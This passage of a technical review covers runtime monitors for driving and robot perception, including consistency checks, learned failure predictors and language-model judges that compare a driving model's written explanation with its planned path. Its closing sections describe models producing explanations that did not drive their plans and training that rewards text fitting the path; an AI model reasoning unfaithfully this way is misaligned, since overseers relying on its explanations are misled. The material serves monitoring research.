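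The results on retinal scans show that a network can be consistently wrong. One network classified only 63% of the scans correctly but gave 91% of the altered copies the same label as the originals. It recognised only 12% of cases of drusen (deposits under the retina), which were rare in its training data, and its wrong answers for them were as stable as its other answers. One of the six tests was uninformative, because the scans' resolution was so low that rotating them by 2 degrees left every scan unchanged.

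### Results for depth estimation

A depth network estimates a distance for every pixel. *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis, 2025) tested several ways of predicting where these distances are wrong. Each test removed the pixels with the highest predicted uncertainty first and measured the error of those that remained. The table gives the average reduction in root-mean-square error compared with removing pixels at random. A negative value means the method did worse than random removal.

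| Signal | KITTI streets | NYU indoor scenes | Time per KITTI image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the image and its mirrored copy | 0.41 m | 0.09 m | 12 ms |
| Variance over the image and four altered copies | −0.21 m | 0.15 m | 29 ms |
| Gradients of the mirror difference | 2.83 m | 0.12 m | 19 ms |

The gradient method measures how sensitive the mirror difference is to small changes in the network's internal activity. On streets, it located errors far better than the difference itself and took about three times as long as a single pass, which takes 6 milliseconds. Indoors, the variance over altered copies did best of the three. The street network learned from unlabelled video and the indoor network from measured depths, so the scenes alone may not explain the reversal.

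Another option is to train the network to predict a variance, which estimates its own error in a single pass. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models*, Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025) compared this with four alternatives, including running the network on altered copies of the input. They tested Depth Anything V2, a large pretrained depth network, on four datasets and judged variance prediction particularly promising.

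### Comparing viewpoints

Where two cameras' views overlap, the transformation between them follows from the cameras' positions and orientations on the vehicle. A left-right depth check turns each pixel of the right depth map into a point in space and projects the point into the left image. It then compares the point's distance with the left depth map. *In Depth We Trust* (2026), on reconstructing 3D scenes from photographs, marks a left-image pixel as inconsistent if the difference exceeds a threshold or no point lands there. A driving monitor should treat a pixel without a point as unknown, because an object may be blocking the right camera's view.

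Comparing estimates from nearby cameras reveals little about an error in overall scale. Suppose a network overestimates every distance by 20% and a car is 20 metres ahead. From each camera's image, the network places the car 24 metres away along that camera's line of sight. If two cameras are 50 centimetres apart, their estimated positions for the car differ by only 20% of that spacing, or 10 centimetres, although both are wrong by 4 metres.

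Comparing the images themselves is more sensitive. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 20 metres away shifts by 1,000 × 0.5 / 20 = 25 pixels between cameras 0.5 metres apart. If it were at the reported 24 metres, it would shift by about 21. The 4-pixel mismatch is visible on a textured surface but not on a blank wall. *M2Depth* (2026) uses agreement between several views to override wrong depths a network estimated from one image.

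The vehicle's movement provides more widely spaced viewpoints. If the car drives 10 metres towards a parked van, from 40 metres away to 30, the same network reports 48 and then 36 metres. These distances imply that the car moved 12 metres, but the wheel sensors measured 10. The test works only with a stationary object and, like other checks over time, can't reveal a constant offset.

Using another network to judge whether the views fit together would add another source of error. *Can These Views Be One Scene?* (2026) examines how learned 3D models hallucinate when used this way and proposes scores based on COLMAP, a program that uses classical geometry.

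### Errors that survive every transformation

All these comparisons use outputs from the same weights, so the errors in those outputs can be even more closely correlated than errors from separately trained networks. A network that can't recognise an overturned truck may miss it in the original image, the mirrored copy and the views from both cameras.

Training can remove the disagreement without removing the error. Developers often add mirrored images to the training data, which encourages symmetrical answers whether or not they are right. Yang and Patras still found a useful signal after such training, so it doesn't always disappear. A stronger case is the common practice of averaging the depth maps from an image and its mirrored copy, which *Deep Learning-based Depth Estimation Methods from Monocular Image and Videos* (2024) traces to Godard and colleagues. If *M* is mirroring, the averaged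 output is

*g*(*x*) = ½[*f*(*x*) + *Mf*(*Mx*)]

Mirroring an image twice restores the original, so the averaged output *g* satisfies *g*(*Mx*) = *Mg*(*x*) for every image *x*. It therefore always passes the mirror test, even if both depth maps are wrong. A monitor has to compare the two maps before the software averages them.

The same applies to comparisons between cameras. *Boosting Multi-View Stereo with Depth Foundation Model* (2025) describes training methods that use the predicted depths to warp one image onto another and then minimise the difference. A network trained this way has learned to make the images match, so comparing them often can't detect the errors that remain. Network design can have a similar effect. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) presents a detector whose internal features change more predictably as the car moves forward, though it takes about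 twice as long to run. Its greater consistency doesn't show that any particular distance is correct.

A violated relation can also be a false alarm if the transformation changes the right answer. Mirroring a "turn left" sign produces a "turn right" sign, so the expected class must change too. Mirrored text may also look unlike anything in the training data. Ayerdi and colleagues note that mirroring doesn't suit overtaking, which is usually allowed on only one side. *DeepTest* found that rotating a road image can change the correct steering angle.

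### Extra passes or a second channel

At ten frames a second, a car has 100 milliseconds to process each frame. Processing Manoharan and colleagues' nine copies of the input one after another took about 265 milliseconds on a data-centre processor. Adding one mirrored copy roughly doubles the network's computing. Testing only every fifth frame would reduce the extra computing to about 20%, but could delay an alarm by almost half a second. Comparing images from different cameras or vehicle positions needs few or no extra passes if the network already processes those images.

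For missed objects, the choice depends on how often a miss recurs in the altered copy. Suppose a camera channel misses 1,000 of a million objects and 90% of these misses recur after mirroring. The mirror test can reveal at most 100 of them, leaving 900. A lidar channel with the same miss rate and a correlation of 0.1 would leave 101 objects missed by both channels, as calculated earlier. To do as well, the camera network would have to detect about nine in ten of the objects it missed in the original image when it processes the mirrored copy. Developers can measure this share on labelled images before they decide.

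If most misses recur in the extra pass, the money and computing are better spent on a second channel with a different sensor. A different sensor is also better for catching distance errors, because a lidar measures distance directly. An extra pass makes more sense on a robot that can carry only one camera, or when sensor noise causes most of the errors. It is also useful after a drive, when computing time matters less and developers need to choose which images to label.

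## Failure predictors trained on consistency labels

An operator can fit a depth sensor to a few robots, record where its readings disagree with the robots' camera-based perception, and train a network to recognise the kinds of image on which that perception fails. The rest of the fleet can then run this network with cameras alone. In this approach, which researchers call introspective perception, a second model takes the same input as the first and predicts where the first will fail.

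In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) developed the approach for a drone that flew through dense forest with one forward-facing camera. The drone's software built a depth map and chose among 78 possible paths, each 5 metres long. To collect training data, the researchers mounted a stereo camera beside the single one and ran both systems on the same flights. They treated the stereo result as correct and trained the predictor to estimate, for each image, the share of paths that the single-camera software had correctly classified as safe or unsafe. This gave them 60,000 images without hand labelling.

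The predictor takes the current image and the optical flow, which is the apparent motion of each pixel between frames, and outputs a failure score from 0 to 1. When the score exceeded 0.5, the drone moved without rotating for about three seconds to get a better view, then resumed its flight. The flagged images included overexposed scenes, fast rotations and open ground unlike anything in the training data.

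With the predictor, the drone flew further before the pilot had to intervene, averaging more than 1,000 metres. On recorded images, the predictor also identified bad depth maps better than the vision software's own uncertainty estimate did. But the test flights had no ground truth, so they don't show how many of the alarms were necessary.

### How IVOA labels image patches

*IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019) predicts failures for small patches of an image rather than giving the whole image a single score, so it can identify which parts of the scene a robot is likely to misperceive. The wheeled robot in the paper finds obstacles with two cameras, and during training it also carries a Kinect, a cheap depth sensor that uses infrared light.

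For each point on a grid on the ground ahead, the stereo system and the Kinect separately classify the area within 10 centimetres as free of obstacles or not. The software then finds that point in the left camera's image, cuts out a 100-by-100-pixel patch around it, and labels the patch using the two results.

| Stereo system | Kinect | Label for the patch |
|---|---|---|
| free | free | correctly free |
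| obstacle | obstacle | correctly detected obstacle |
| obstacle | free | phantom obstacle |
| free | obstacle | missed obstacle |

(The paper's abstract describes disagreements between plans, but its algorithm compares individual ground points, which determine where a plan can go.)

A neural network learns to predict the label from the patch alone. It processes each patch 20 times, each time with a random half of the neurons in two layers switched off, and the variation among its predictions serves as an estimate of its uncertainty.

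The data came from 1.4 kilometres of driving over carpet, tiles, asphalt and concrete, and included about 120,000 images and 6 million patches. On separate test drives, the network's accuracy averaged about 90% across the four classes. Discarding the 30% of patches with the highest uncertainty raised it to more than 96%. A robot would still need another way to judge the discarded patches.

Even 96% accuracy can mean many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of patches are failures, and the network detects 96% of them but also labels 4% of the good patches as failures. Only about a fifth of its alarms would be correct.

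A prediction of "missed obstacle" gives the monitor a place to check. The network is in effect a second obstacle detector that learned from the Kinect, but it can't replace an independent channel because it uses one of the stereo system's images.

Rabiee and Biswas also grouped the patches with predicted failures by appearance. The two main groups were reflections or glare, and dark strips at the bottom of walls. When they trained the predictor for a different stereo program, it learned that program's weaknesses. For example, it correctly predicted that one program would miss a blank wall that the other could detect.

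### Labels from other sensors and later estimates

*Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) generalises the method to other perception tasks. Suppose the true state is *x* and the system outputs *x̂* = *x* + *e*. The predictor has to learn how the size and direction of the error *e* depend on the input. Rabiee and Biswas obtain training examples of *e* in two ways.

One way is to use a more accurate sensor as a supervisor. If the supervisor reports *x̂*′ = *x* + *e*′, the difference between the reports is

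*x̂* − *x̂*′ = *e* − *e*′

When the supervisor's error *e*′ is close to zero, this difference is a good estimate of *e*. The supervisor can also be a slower program that processes the same recordings after the drive.

The other way uses consistency over space and time. As a robot moves, it sees the same objects from more positions and can revise its earlier estimates. Let *x̂*(*s*|*t*) be the estimate of the state at an earlier time *s*, revised with all the data up to time *t*. A function *H* converts it into the expected state at time *t*, for example by allowing for the robot's movement. The error estimate is then

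*x̂*(*t*) − *H*(*x̂*(*s*|*t*))

This assumes that the revised estimate is nearly true. More data can average out random errors, but a constant offset can survive every revision.

For localisation, the researchers used ORB-SLAM, a program that builds a map from camera images while tracking the camera's position on it. ORB-SLAM follows distinctive points from image to image, estimates their positions in space and calculates where each should appear in the next image. The distance between a point's calculated and observed positions in the image is the training label. During operation, the predictor estimates this error for every part of the image, and ORB-SLAM gives less weight to points in areas where the predicted error is high.

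| Data | Position error, original | Position error, with predictor | Distance between tracking failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI streets | 0.77% | 0.77% | no failures |
| EuRoC drone flights | 5.64% | 4.74% | one failure with each version |
| University campus | 9.20% | 5.85% | 357 m originally, 621 m with predictor |
| Simulated city | 18.20% | 12.25% | 313 m originally, 450 m with predictor |

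The predictor helped most in difficult scenes. It learned to treat the robot's own shadow, reflections, lens flare and pedestrians as unreliable, although nobody had listed them in advance. But in two simulated drives with fast turns, it caused more tracking failures because the system rejected unreliable points and found too few others to replace them.

The campus result depends partly on another perception system, a lidar mapping program. The researchers used it both to provide the reference positions and to vet the training labels. They accepted the camera's estimated movement only if it passed a chi-square test for compatibility with the lidar's. An error in the lidar program could therefore affect both training and evaluation. The simulation doesn't have this problem because its true positions are known.

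For depth, the researchers tested GA-Net, a neural network that estimates distances from two camera images, and counted a pixel as a failure if the estimate was off by more than 1 metre. They compared the predictor with an ensemble of three separately trained copies of GA-Net, whose disagreement signals uncertainty. The published scores are consistent with averages over failed and correct pixels. If they are such averages, about 2.5% of pixels were failures. The predictor found roughly 80% of them, and about 27% of its alarms were correct. The ensemble found about 74%, and 33% of its alarms were correct.

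The predictor gave a similar warning to the ensemble's but took 17 milliseconds per image instead of 245. However, the experiment used a simulator that supplied exact distances for the labels, so it doesn't show how well the predictor would work with labels that contain a real supervisor's mistakes.

### Planning around predicted failures

A robot can use these predictions to choose its route. In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021) represent a building or neighbourhood as a network of places connected by routes. Each route has an expected travel time and a probability of failure, and the planner minimises the expected total cost, including recovery from failures.

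Suppose a corridor takes 60 seconds, a failure there adds another 300 seconds, and a detour takes 90 seconds. If *p* is the probability of failure, the corridor's expected time is 60 + 300*p* seconds, so the detour is faster on average when *p* is above 10%.

To estimate *p*, one network first finds image patches where the depth is probably wrong. Two more networks predict whether those errors would stop the robot. One processes all the flagged patches together in their original positions, and the other processes them individually. The system accepts a warning only if both support it. This stage distinguishes catastrophic failures, such as collisions, from recoverable ones, such as stopping for a phantom obstacle. Consistency labels are not enough to train it because they identify depth errors but not their consequences. A human operator also has to signal when the robot fails.

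The planner updates its belief about a route each time the robot travels along it:

new odds of failure = old odds × predicted odds / prior odds

If the prior probability of failure is 1%, a prediction of 50% on the first trip raises the belief to 50%, and the same prediction on the second trip raises it to 99%. The formula treats the two predictions as independent evidence, although the robot may have seen the same wall twice and made the same mistake. If the planner then avoids the route, the robot collects no new evidence there to correct the belief.

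Rabiee and colleagues compared their planner with one that counts past failures on each route, and so can avoid failures only after some have occurred. The new planner completed 97 of 100 simulated tasks, while the failure-counting planner completed 83. It also completed all 20 tasks on a floor of a real building, where the other completed 16, and all 11 in a small indoor maze, where the other completed 8. In an unfamiliar simulated environment, the new planner correctly recognised just over 70% of each type of failure. A network trained to predict navigation failures directly from whole images did about as well in a familiar environment but much worse in a new one.

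*Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) describes a robot that instead adapts after a failure, such as when strong light overexposes its infrared depth sensor and disturbs its estimate of its own movement. This approach suits slow robots that can survive the first failure.

### Wrong labels from the supervisor

The predictor learns from *e* − *e*′, so its labels include the supervisor's errors as well as the camera system's.

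| Scene | Camera system | Supervisor | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass door that both sensors see through | free | free | correctly free, although both missed the door |
| Shelf above the scanning plane of a flat lidar | obstacle | free | phantom obstacle, although the camera was right |
| Free floor beside a box, with the supervisor turned slightly | free | obstacle | missed obstacle, although the camera was right |
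| Surface from which the supervisor gets no reading | either answer | no data | none |

The glass door causes a common-mode error. According to *When Depth Lies* (2026), depth sensors can measure the surface behind a transparent object, and mixed foreground and background can also mislead stereo cameras. If the door is 2 metres away and both systems measure 5 metres to the wall behind it, *e* and *e*′ are both 3 metres and cancel. The label therefore wrongly marks the image as reliable, and training on more recordings of glass doors would reinforce the mistake.

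Data can be missing from the scenes that matter most for training a failure predictor. The Kinect doesn't work well in strong sunlight, so Rabiee and Biswas could collect few labels in conditions where glare is likely. In *Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation*, Pushparaju, Mattam and Arab (2026) found that a different type of depth camera lost up to 78% of its pixels on reflective surfaces in a corridor. Their robot fills the gaps with a neural network's distance estimates, scaled to match the surviving pixels. A predictor trained with these estimates would also inherit the network's errors.

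Calibration errors produce wrong labels even when both sensors work. If the supervisor is misaligned by one degree, a point 5 metres away shifts by about 9 centimetres, almost the full 10-centimetre radius of IVOA's test areas. The two systems will disagree near the edges of many obstacles. If 1% of patches were real failures and calibration errors made another 1% look like failures, half of the failure labels would be wrong, and the predictor would learn to predict failures near edges.

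Testing with the same supervisor would not expose this problem, because the test labels would contain the same errors. IVOA's 96% accuracy therefore measures agreement with Kinect-based labels. To find out how often those labels are wrong, developers need a sample checked by people or by a different, carefully calibrated sensor.

Mostegel, Rumpler and colleagues (2016) point out in *Using Self-Contradiction to Learn Confidence Measures in Stereo Vision* that laser measurements also need careful alignment with the images, and that people had to remove obvious errors from outdoor datasets. They instead compare depth maps made by one stereo program from different positions. Depth maps from nearly the same position tend to share errors, so a measurement counts as a vote only if another view at least 10 degrees away supports it. A vote goes against a distance if, for example, the reported surface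 would block another camera's view of something that camera can see. Areas without enough evidence get no label.

Three existing methods for judging stereo measurements performed better when trained on these labels than when trained on a smaller set of laser labels. Some labels are still "consistent but incorrect", in the paper's words. Requiring a larger angle reduces the number of these errors but leaves more of the image unlabelled. The method also needs a stationary scene, which excludes the moving cars and pedestrians that a vehicle most needs to detect.

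The predictor can also miss what the perception system misses, because both use the same input. Rabiee and Biswas answer that predicting failure is an easier task. A network may fail to estimate distances in a dark image but still recognise that the image is too dark. Their argument is convincing for darkness, blur and glare, which are visible in the image, but less so for an unfamiliar object in good light, such as an overturned truck, unless similar failures occurred in the training data.

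### Self-supervised predictors from 2025 and 2026

Dolatabadi, Ayar and Javanmardi (2025), in *Towards Robust LiDAR Localization*, train a network to predict from a single lidar scan how uncertain the scan's alignment with other lidar data will be. They create the labels by repeating the alignment from many random starting positions and measuring how widely the results vary. Using the predictions in a Kalman filter improved the estimated positions. But if every start leads to the same wrong alignment, for example one shifted along a row of identical pillars, the results hardly vary and the label indicates low uncertainty.

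*Self-supervised Geometry Reasoning for LiDAR Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2026) describes a loop in which the estimated path supplies training labels for a network that models the surrounding surfaces and their uncertainty. The network's output then improves the next path estimate. This reduced position errors on KITTI without using true positions for training. However, the loop could preserve an error shared by the path and the surfaces, because both can be wrong and still be consistent with each other.

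*Con-DSO* (2026) trains a network on 111 synthetic recordings to predict how large the errors in brightness and distance will be when a program matches successive images. The training penalises both overconfidence and excessive uncertainty. Because the recordings are simulated, the labels don't depend on a real depth sensor that could be faulty, but the predictor may not handle reflections or sensor faults that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

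Developers can also combine automatic labels with a few human ones. *FailureSpot* (2026), which predicts failures of robot control policies rather than of perception, first trains on labels derived from the size and consistency of the planned movements. People then label only the recordings the predictor is least sure about. In perception, this would correct some labels with little human work, but it could miss errors the predictor is confident about, such as glass doors classified as free space.

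### TRIM and the difficulty of predicting missed objects

Failures can be hard to predict even with better labels. *TRIM*, the lidar monitor from October 2026 described earlier, learns from human labels, so it avoids a supervisor sensor's errors. It also uses the detector's internal activity, which Ferreira and colleagues suggested could improve predictors that use only the input. *LFA* (2026), on camera-based detectors, also describes using internal activity as a promising recent direction.

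The best version of TRIM summarises the activity in two parts of a lidar detector as 1,920 numbers per frame, such as averages and maximum values. A small network processes these numbers over four frames. TRIM monitors a corridor that extends 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to each side. An object counts as missed if the detector reports nothing of the same class within 3 metres of it, so a badly misplaced detection also counts as a miss.

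The researchers trained the monitor on about 22,500 frames and tested it on 6,019 others, 918 of which contained a miss. Adding past frames raised the ranking score (AUROC) only from 0.686 to 0.704, and most of that gain came from a single earlier frame. The result varied little across three training runs, but all three used the same 150 test scenes, so they don't show how much it would vary on other roads.

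The table shows how the best version's results change as developers make it more sensitive. The last column is calculated from the share of test frames that contained a miss.

| Frames with a miss that raise an alarm | Frames without a miss that raise an alarm | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

To catch 99% of the frames with a miss, every version would also raise a false alarm in more than 90% of the frames without one. These results aren't directly comparable with IVOA's 96% accuracy, because IVOA judges small patches of ground and many of its failures have visible causes such as reflections, while TRIM has to use a summary of the whole frame to detect that one object is missing.

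Some of TRIM's signal may also come from how crowded the scene is, because a frame with more objects has more chances for a miss. The published baselines include confidence scores but not a count of detected objects, which would help test this explanation. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes a similar comparison for planning software. It tests whether adding internal activity to data on the car's own motion and planned path improves a monitor's failure predictions.

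At the least sensitive setting in the table, about one alarm in four is correct. These alarms could help developers choose recordings for people to label. For use on the road, TRIM's developers recommend combining its output with other evidence.

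## Monitoring end-to-end driving models

Most of the checks described so far need a list of detected objects, or at least a detector whose errors a monitor can learn to predict. An end-to-end driving model is a single neural network that takes camera images, sometimes with other sensor data, and outputs a planned path, usually as a series of positions for the next few seconds. It may not output a list of objects, in which case a monitor has no boxes to follow from frame to frame, no pedestrian heights to check and no distances to compare with a lidar's. If the network misses a pedestrian, the only visible sign may be a path that runs through where the pedestrian is standing.

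Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, write that industry is moving from separate modules towards larger combined systems and end-to-end models. Their examples include NVIDIA's Alpamayo and Wayve's LINGO-2. They don't say what share of vehicles use such models, and the move is not complete, since Waymo's researchers published an improved object detector in 2026. Many end-to-end models still produce some description of the scene as a by-product.

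Plans are harder to check than descriptions of the scene because there is often more than one good plan. A car behind a stopped van can wait or pass it, and both may be safe. A disagreement between two plans is therefore weaker evidence of an error than a disagreement about a pedestrian's position, which has only one right answer.

### Comparing each plan with the previous one

An end-to-end model calculates a new plan long before the car has finished the old one. If a plan covers 6.4 seconds and the model replans every tenth of a second, successive plans overlap for 6.3 seconds, and a monitor can compare them over that period. *SPHINX* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the change in the control command from one frame to the next:

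*Δ*ₜ = ‖*u*ₜ − *u*ₜ₋₁‖

A large value may mean that the model steered left in one frame and right in the next. *SPHINX* uses this measure to choose frames for failure analysis after a drive, not to raise alarms during one.

Much of the testing of such checks has been done on robots that handle objects. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a monitor for robots that choose their movements partly at random. Such a robot may plan to go left around an obstacle in one sample and right in the next without anything being wrong. Sentinel therefore draws a batch of plans at each step and measures how much their distribution has changed from the previous batch over the period both batches cover. It adds up these changes during the task and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of totals from successful runs.

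In a simulated task where two robots close a box, this check flagged 99% of the failed runs and 6% of the successful ones. On a real robot pushing a chair, it flagged eight of ten failures and one of ten successes. But it caught only 44% of the simulated failures in which the robots steadily did the wrong thing.

Sentinel therefore also passes a video of the run to a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two checks caught all ten chair failures and 93% of the steady failures in simulation. GPT-4o, one of the models used, took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable for a stalled robot arm but far too slow for a car approaching a pedestrian.

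*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares a single plan with the one before it, which takes less computation than drawing many plans. The paper tests this on two vision-language-action models, which turn images and a written instruction into movements. The table gives the average score on simulated tasks, where 1 means every failed run ranked above every successful one.

| Check | X-VLA model | π0.5 model |
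|---|---|---|
| Sentinel's comparison of 32 sampled plans | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Comparison of single plans | 0.96 | 0.75 |

The check that needs less computation was almost as good as the other check on one model and much better on the second. Running it together with a test for unusual internal activity added 1 to 3 milliseconds to each plan. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that the combination can still miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions.

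### What a steady plan says about perception

A monitor that looks only for changes between successive plans can flag a correct reaction and accept a dangerous one. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, and its three-second plan ends 45 metres ahead, when a child steps into the road. If the model detects the child and plans to brake at 7.5 m/s², the new plan ends after 15 metres, 30 metres short of the old one. If the model does not detect the child, the new plan matches the old one perfectly.

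An unsteady plan can reveal that a model keeps changing its interpretation of a scene, as Uber's software did before the Tempe crash. A steady plan is much weaker evidence that perception is working, because the plan also stays steady when the model misses the same obstacle in every frame.

Some planners are also designed to keep their plans steady. The planner in *Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025) compares candidate paths with past ones to avoid abrupt changes. This can make the ride smoother, but successive plans then agree partly because of the planner's memory, not because of new images. *MomADv2* (2026) treats outdated memory as a source of error and tries to suppress it. As with a tracker that hides flicker, a monitor would get more information from the candidate paths before the planner aligns them.

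Training can have a similar effect on comparisons between the plan and the scene. *Echo Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) trains a model to predict a path, reconstruct the current scene from that path and reduce any mismatch. The paper reports fewer collisions, but the check runs only in training. If a monitor repeated the check on the road, a small mismatch would partly be a result of that training.

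### Comparing the plan with auxiliary outputs

Developers often train an end-to-end model to produce auxiliary outputs, such as detected objects or an overhead map of the surroundings. These outputs help with training and debugging, and a monitor can use them to check whether the planned path is clear.

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, built such a check for TFv6, a model that uses cameras, lidar and radar. Their guard draws a corridor around the planned path and looks for obstacles inside it. Parked cars beside the road therefore don't trigger braking. For an obstacle that is stationary or moving away, the guard requires a distance of at least

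*d* = *v*²/(2*a*) − *v*ₒ²/(2*a*ₒ) + *vδ*

where *v* and *v*ₒ are the speeds of the car and the obstacle, *a* and *a*ₒ their braking rates, and *δ* the delay before the brakes act. If the gap is too small, the guard replaces the model's command with the closest one that its rules allow. Other rules cover red lights, pedestrians, the speed limit and sharp steering.

The researchers tested the guard in a simulator on 100 routes with familiar hazards and 100 matching routes where the hazards looked different.

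| Result | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar routes completed successfully | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Familiar routes completed successfully | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard prevented many collisions, mostly by slowing the car. The success rates without the guard come from a public leaderboard, while those with it come from the researchers' own runs, so the one-point difference on familiar routes means little.

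The guard also reads radar returns directly and brakes for anything solid in the corridor, even if the network hasn't recognised it. In two of the paper's examples, an unfamiliar object and a wall painted to look like open road, the radar check worked where the camera detections failed. The paper doesn't test the guard without radar, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the auxiliary outputs.

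An auxiliary output may also have little influence on the plan. *SafeDrive* (2026) reports that the plans of another model, DiffusionDrive, hardly improved when its perception improved, and concludes that DiffusionDrive's perception outputs do not directly influence its paths. A correctly reported pedestrian is therefore poor evidence that DiffusionDrive's path takes the pedestrian into account. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that correct intermediate outputs don't guarantee a safe action.

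This matters when the monitor uses the output to explain why the model chose a path, because the output then has to reflect what influenced the choice. When the monitor only tests whether the path is clear, the output just has to be right about the obstacle, so even a detection that the planner ignores can stop the car from hitting a pedestrian. The greater danger for this test is that the plan and the detections usually depend on the same internal features. If those features contain no information about the pedestrian, the detections will omit the pedestrian and the path will appear clear.

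### Reconstructing the camera image

SelfOracle, which Andrea Stocco and colleagues introduced in 2020, checks the input rather than the plan. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Developers train the autoencoder on ordinary driving, so it tends to reconstruct familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. SelfOracle raises an alarm when the reconstruction differs greatly from the original image.

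This works without an object list, but it can raise alarms about harmless scenes, as other detectors of unfamiliar inputs do. In the box-closing experiment by Agia and colleagues, three other measures of unfamiliarity raised an alarm in every run with boxes of unusual size, although the robots succeeded in 41% of those runs.

### Comparing stated reasoning with the chosen path

Some vision-language-action models for driving also write a short explanation of each plan, such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red." In a paper first posted in August 2026, Yu and colleagues examined whether a monitor could treat this text as a specification and check the planned path against it. They used Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available model with 10 billion parameters that plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

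The researchers collected 150 explanations, each paired with a path, in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives. They first judged whether each explanation was reliable, meaning that it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. Only 100 explanations were reliable. Of the 50 that weren't, 43 contained a claim about the scene that was wrong or that the images didn't support, such as that a vehicle in the next lane was directly ahead. Explanations for staying in lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but those for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42.

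Among the 100 reliable explanations, 26 didn't match the path. For example, the text might call for a full stop while the path only slowed the car. Yu and colleagues built three monitors to detect such mismatches:

- **Rule-based:** this monitor converts the text and the path into labels from a fixed list, using about 200 known phrases, and compares the labels.
- **Ego-frame:** a judge model reads the explanation and the planned positions, measured from the car's current position and heading, and scores their consistency from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.
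- **Lane-aware:** the judge also receives the path's distance from the centre of the lane, which the monitor calculates from a detailed map.

The lane information matters on curves. In one case the model wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road curved right. The car moved from 0.96 metres right of the lane centre to 0.54 metres left of it, which matched the text.

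The study tested four judges: Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a large open one; Claude Opus 5.5, a leading commercial model; and Jev 1.14, which gives a probability for each possible score instead of writing text. It also tested two baselines that ignore the explanation. One is SelfOracle, in two versions, and the other raises an alarm if another road user is in the area the car could reach within two seconds.

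People had labelled 9 of the 100 paths unsafe and 91 safe. The table gives the number of plans that each monitor flagged.

| Monitor | Inconsistent (of 26) | Consistent (of 74) | Unsafe (of 9) | Safe (of 91) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 9 | 13 | 2 | 20 | 0.002 s |
| Ego-frame, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 5 | 28 | not measured |
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 | not measured |
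| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 7 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |
| SelfOracle, single-layer | – | – | 3 | 16 | – |
| SelfOracle, variational | – | – | 0 | 3 | – |
| Two-second area | – | – | 4 | 33 | – |

Lane information raised all four judges' F1 scores for detecting inconsistency, from between 0.56 and 0.62 to between 0.65 and 0.82. Only Jev came close to the model's rate of ten plans a second, while DeepSeek could check about one plan in 38. Requiring two alarms in a row raised the Qwen version's precision from 58% to 88%, but reduced the share of inconsistent plans it caught from 88% to 60%.

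Every lane-aware version flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, as many as a perfect consistency monitor would. The other two paths did what their explanations said, so the correct verdict was "consistent". An explanation is much less detailed than a path. "Change lanes to the left" doesn't specify how fast or how close to other cars, so a path can follow the instruction and still be dangerous. A perfect monitor would also flag 19 safe paths, because many mismatches are harmless.

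Nine unsafe paths are too few for a precise comparison. Even if they were a random sample, detecting seven of them would be compatible with a true detection rate from 40% to 97%. The baselines were also simple. Yu and colleagues note that their simulator didn't provide the traffic-light states and road boundaries that stronger safety monitors need. In a separate set of 15 unsafe plans chosen from hazardous scenes, the lane-aware monitors flagged 7 to 10 and the baselines flagged 1 to 4.

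The test also left out the 50 explanations that people had identified by hand as unreliable. These accompanied eight of the 17 unsafe paths in the full collection. A monitor on the road would need to identify such explanations automatically.

### Whether the written reason drives the plan

A model can write a plausible reason that had no influence on its path. *VLADriveBench*, a 2026 study summarised by Yu and colleagues, tested this by changing the written reasoning. The changes affected the paths of Alpamayo 1.5 but not those of another model, ORION. Another study cited by Yu and colleagues found that further training of Alpamayo models often improved the paths while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

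A third study disturbed the sensor data and found that an Alpamayo model's path changed 5.3 times as much when its reasoning also changed. This is weaker evidence that the reasoning influences the path, because a serious disturbance could change both without either affecting the other.

Developers have also trained some of these models by rewarding agreement between the text and the path. A model can earn this reward by choosing a path that fits its reasoning or by writing text that fits its path. Writing text to fit the path makes the explanation less useful as a check, although the 26 mismatches show that training hadn't removed the signal from Alpamayo 1.5.

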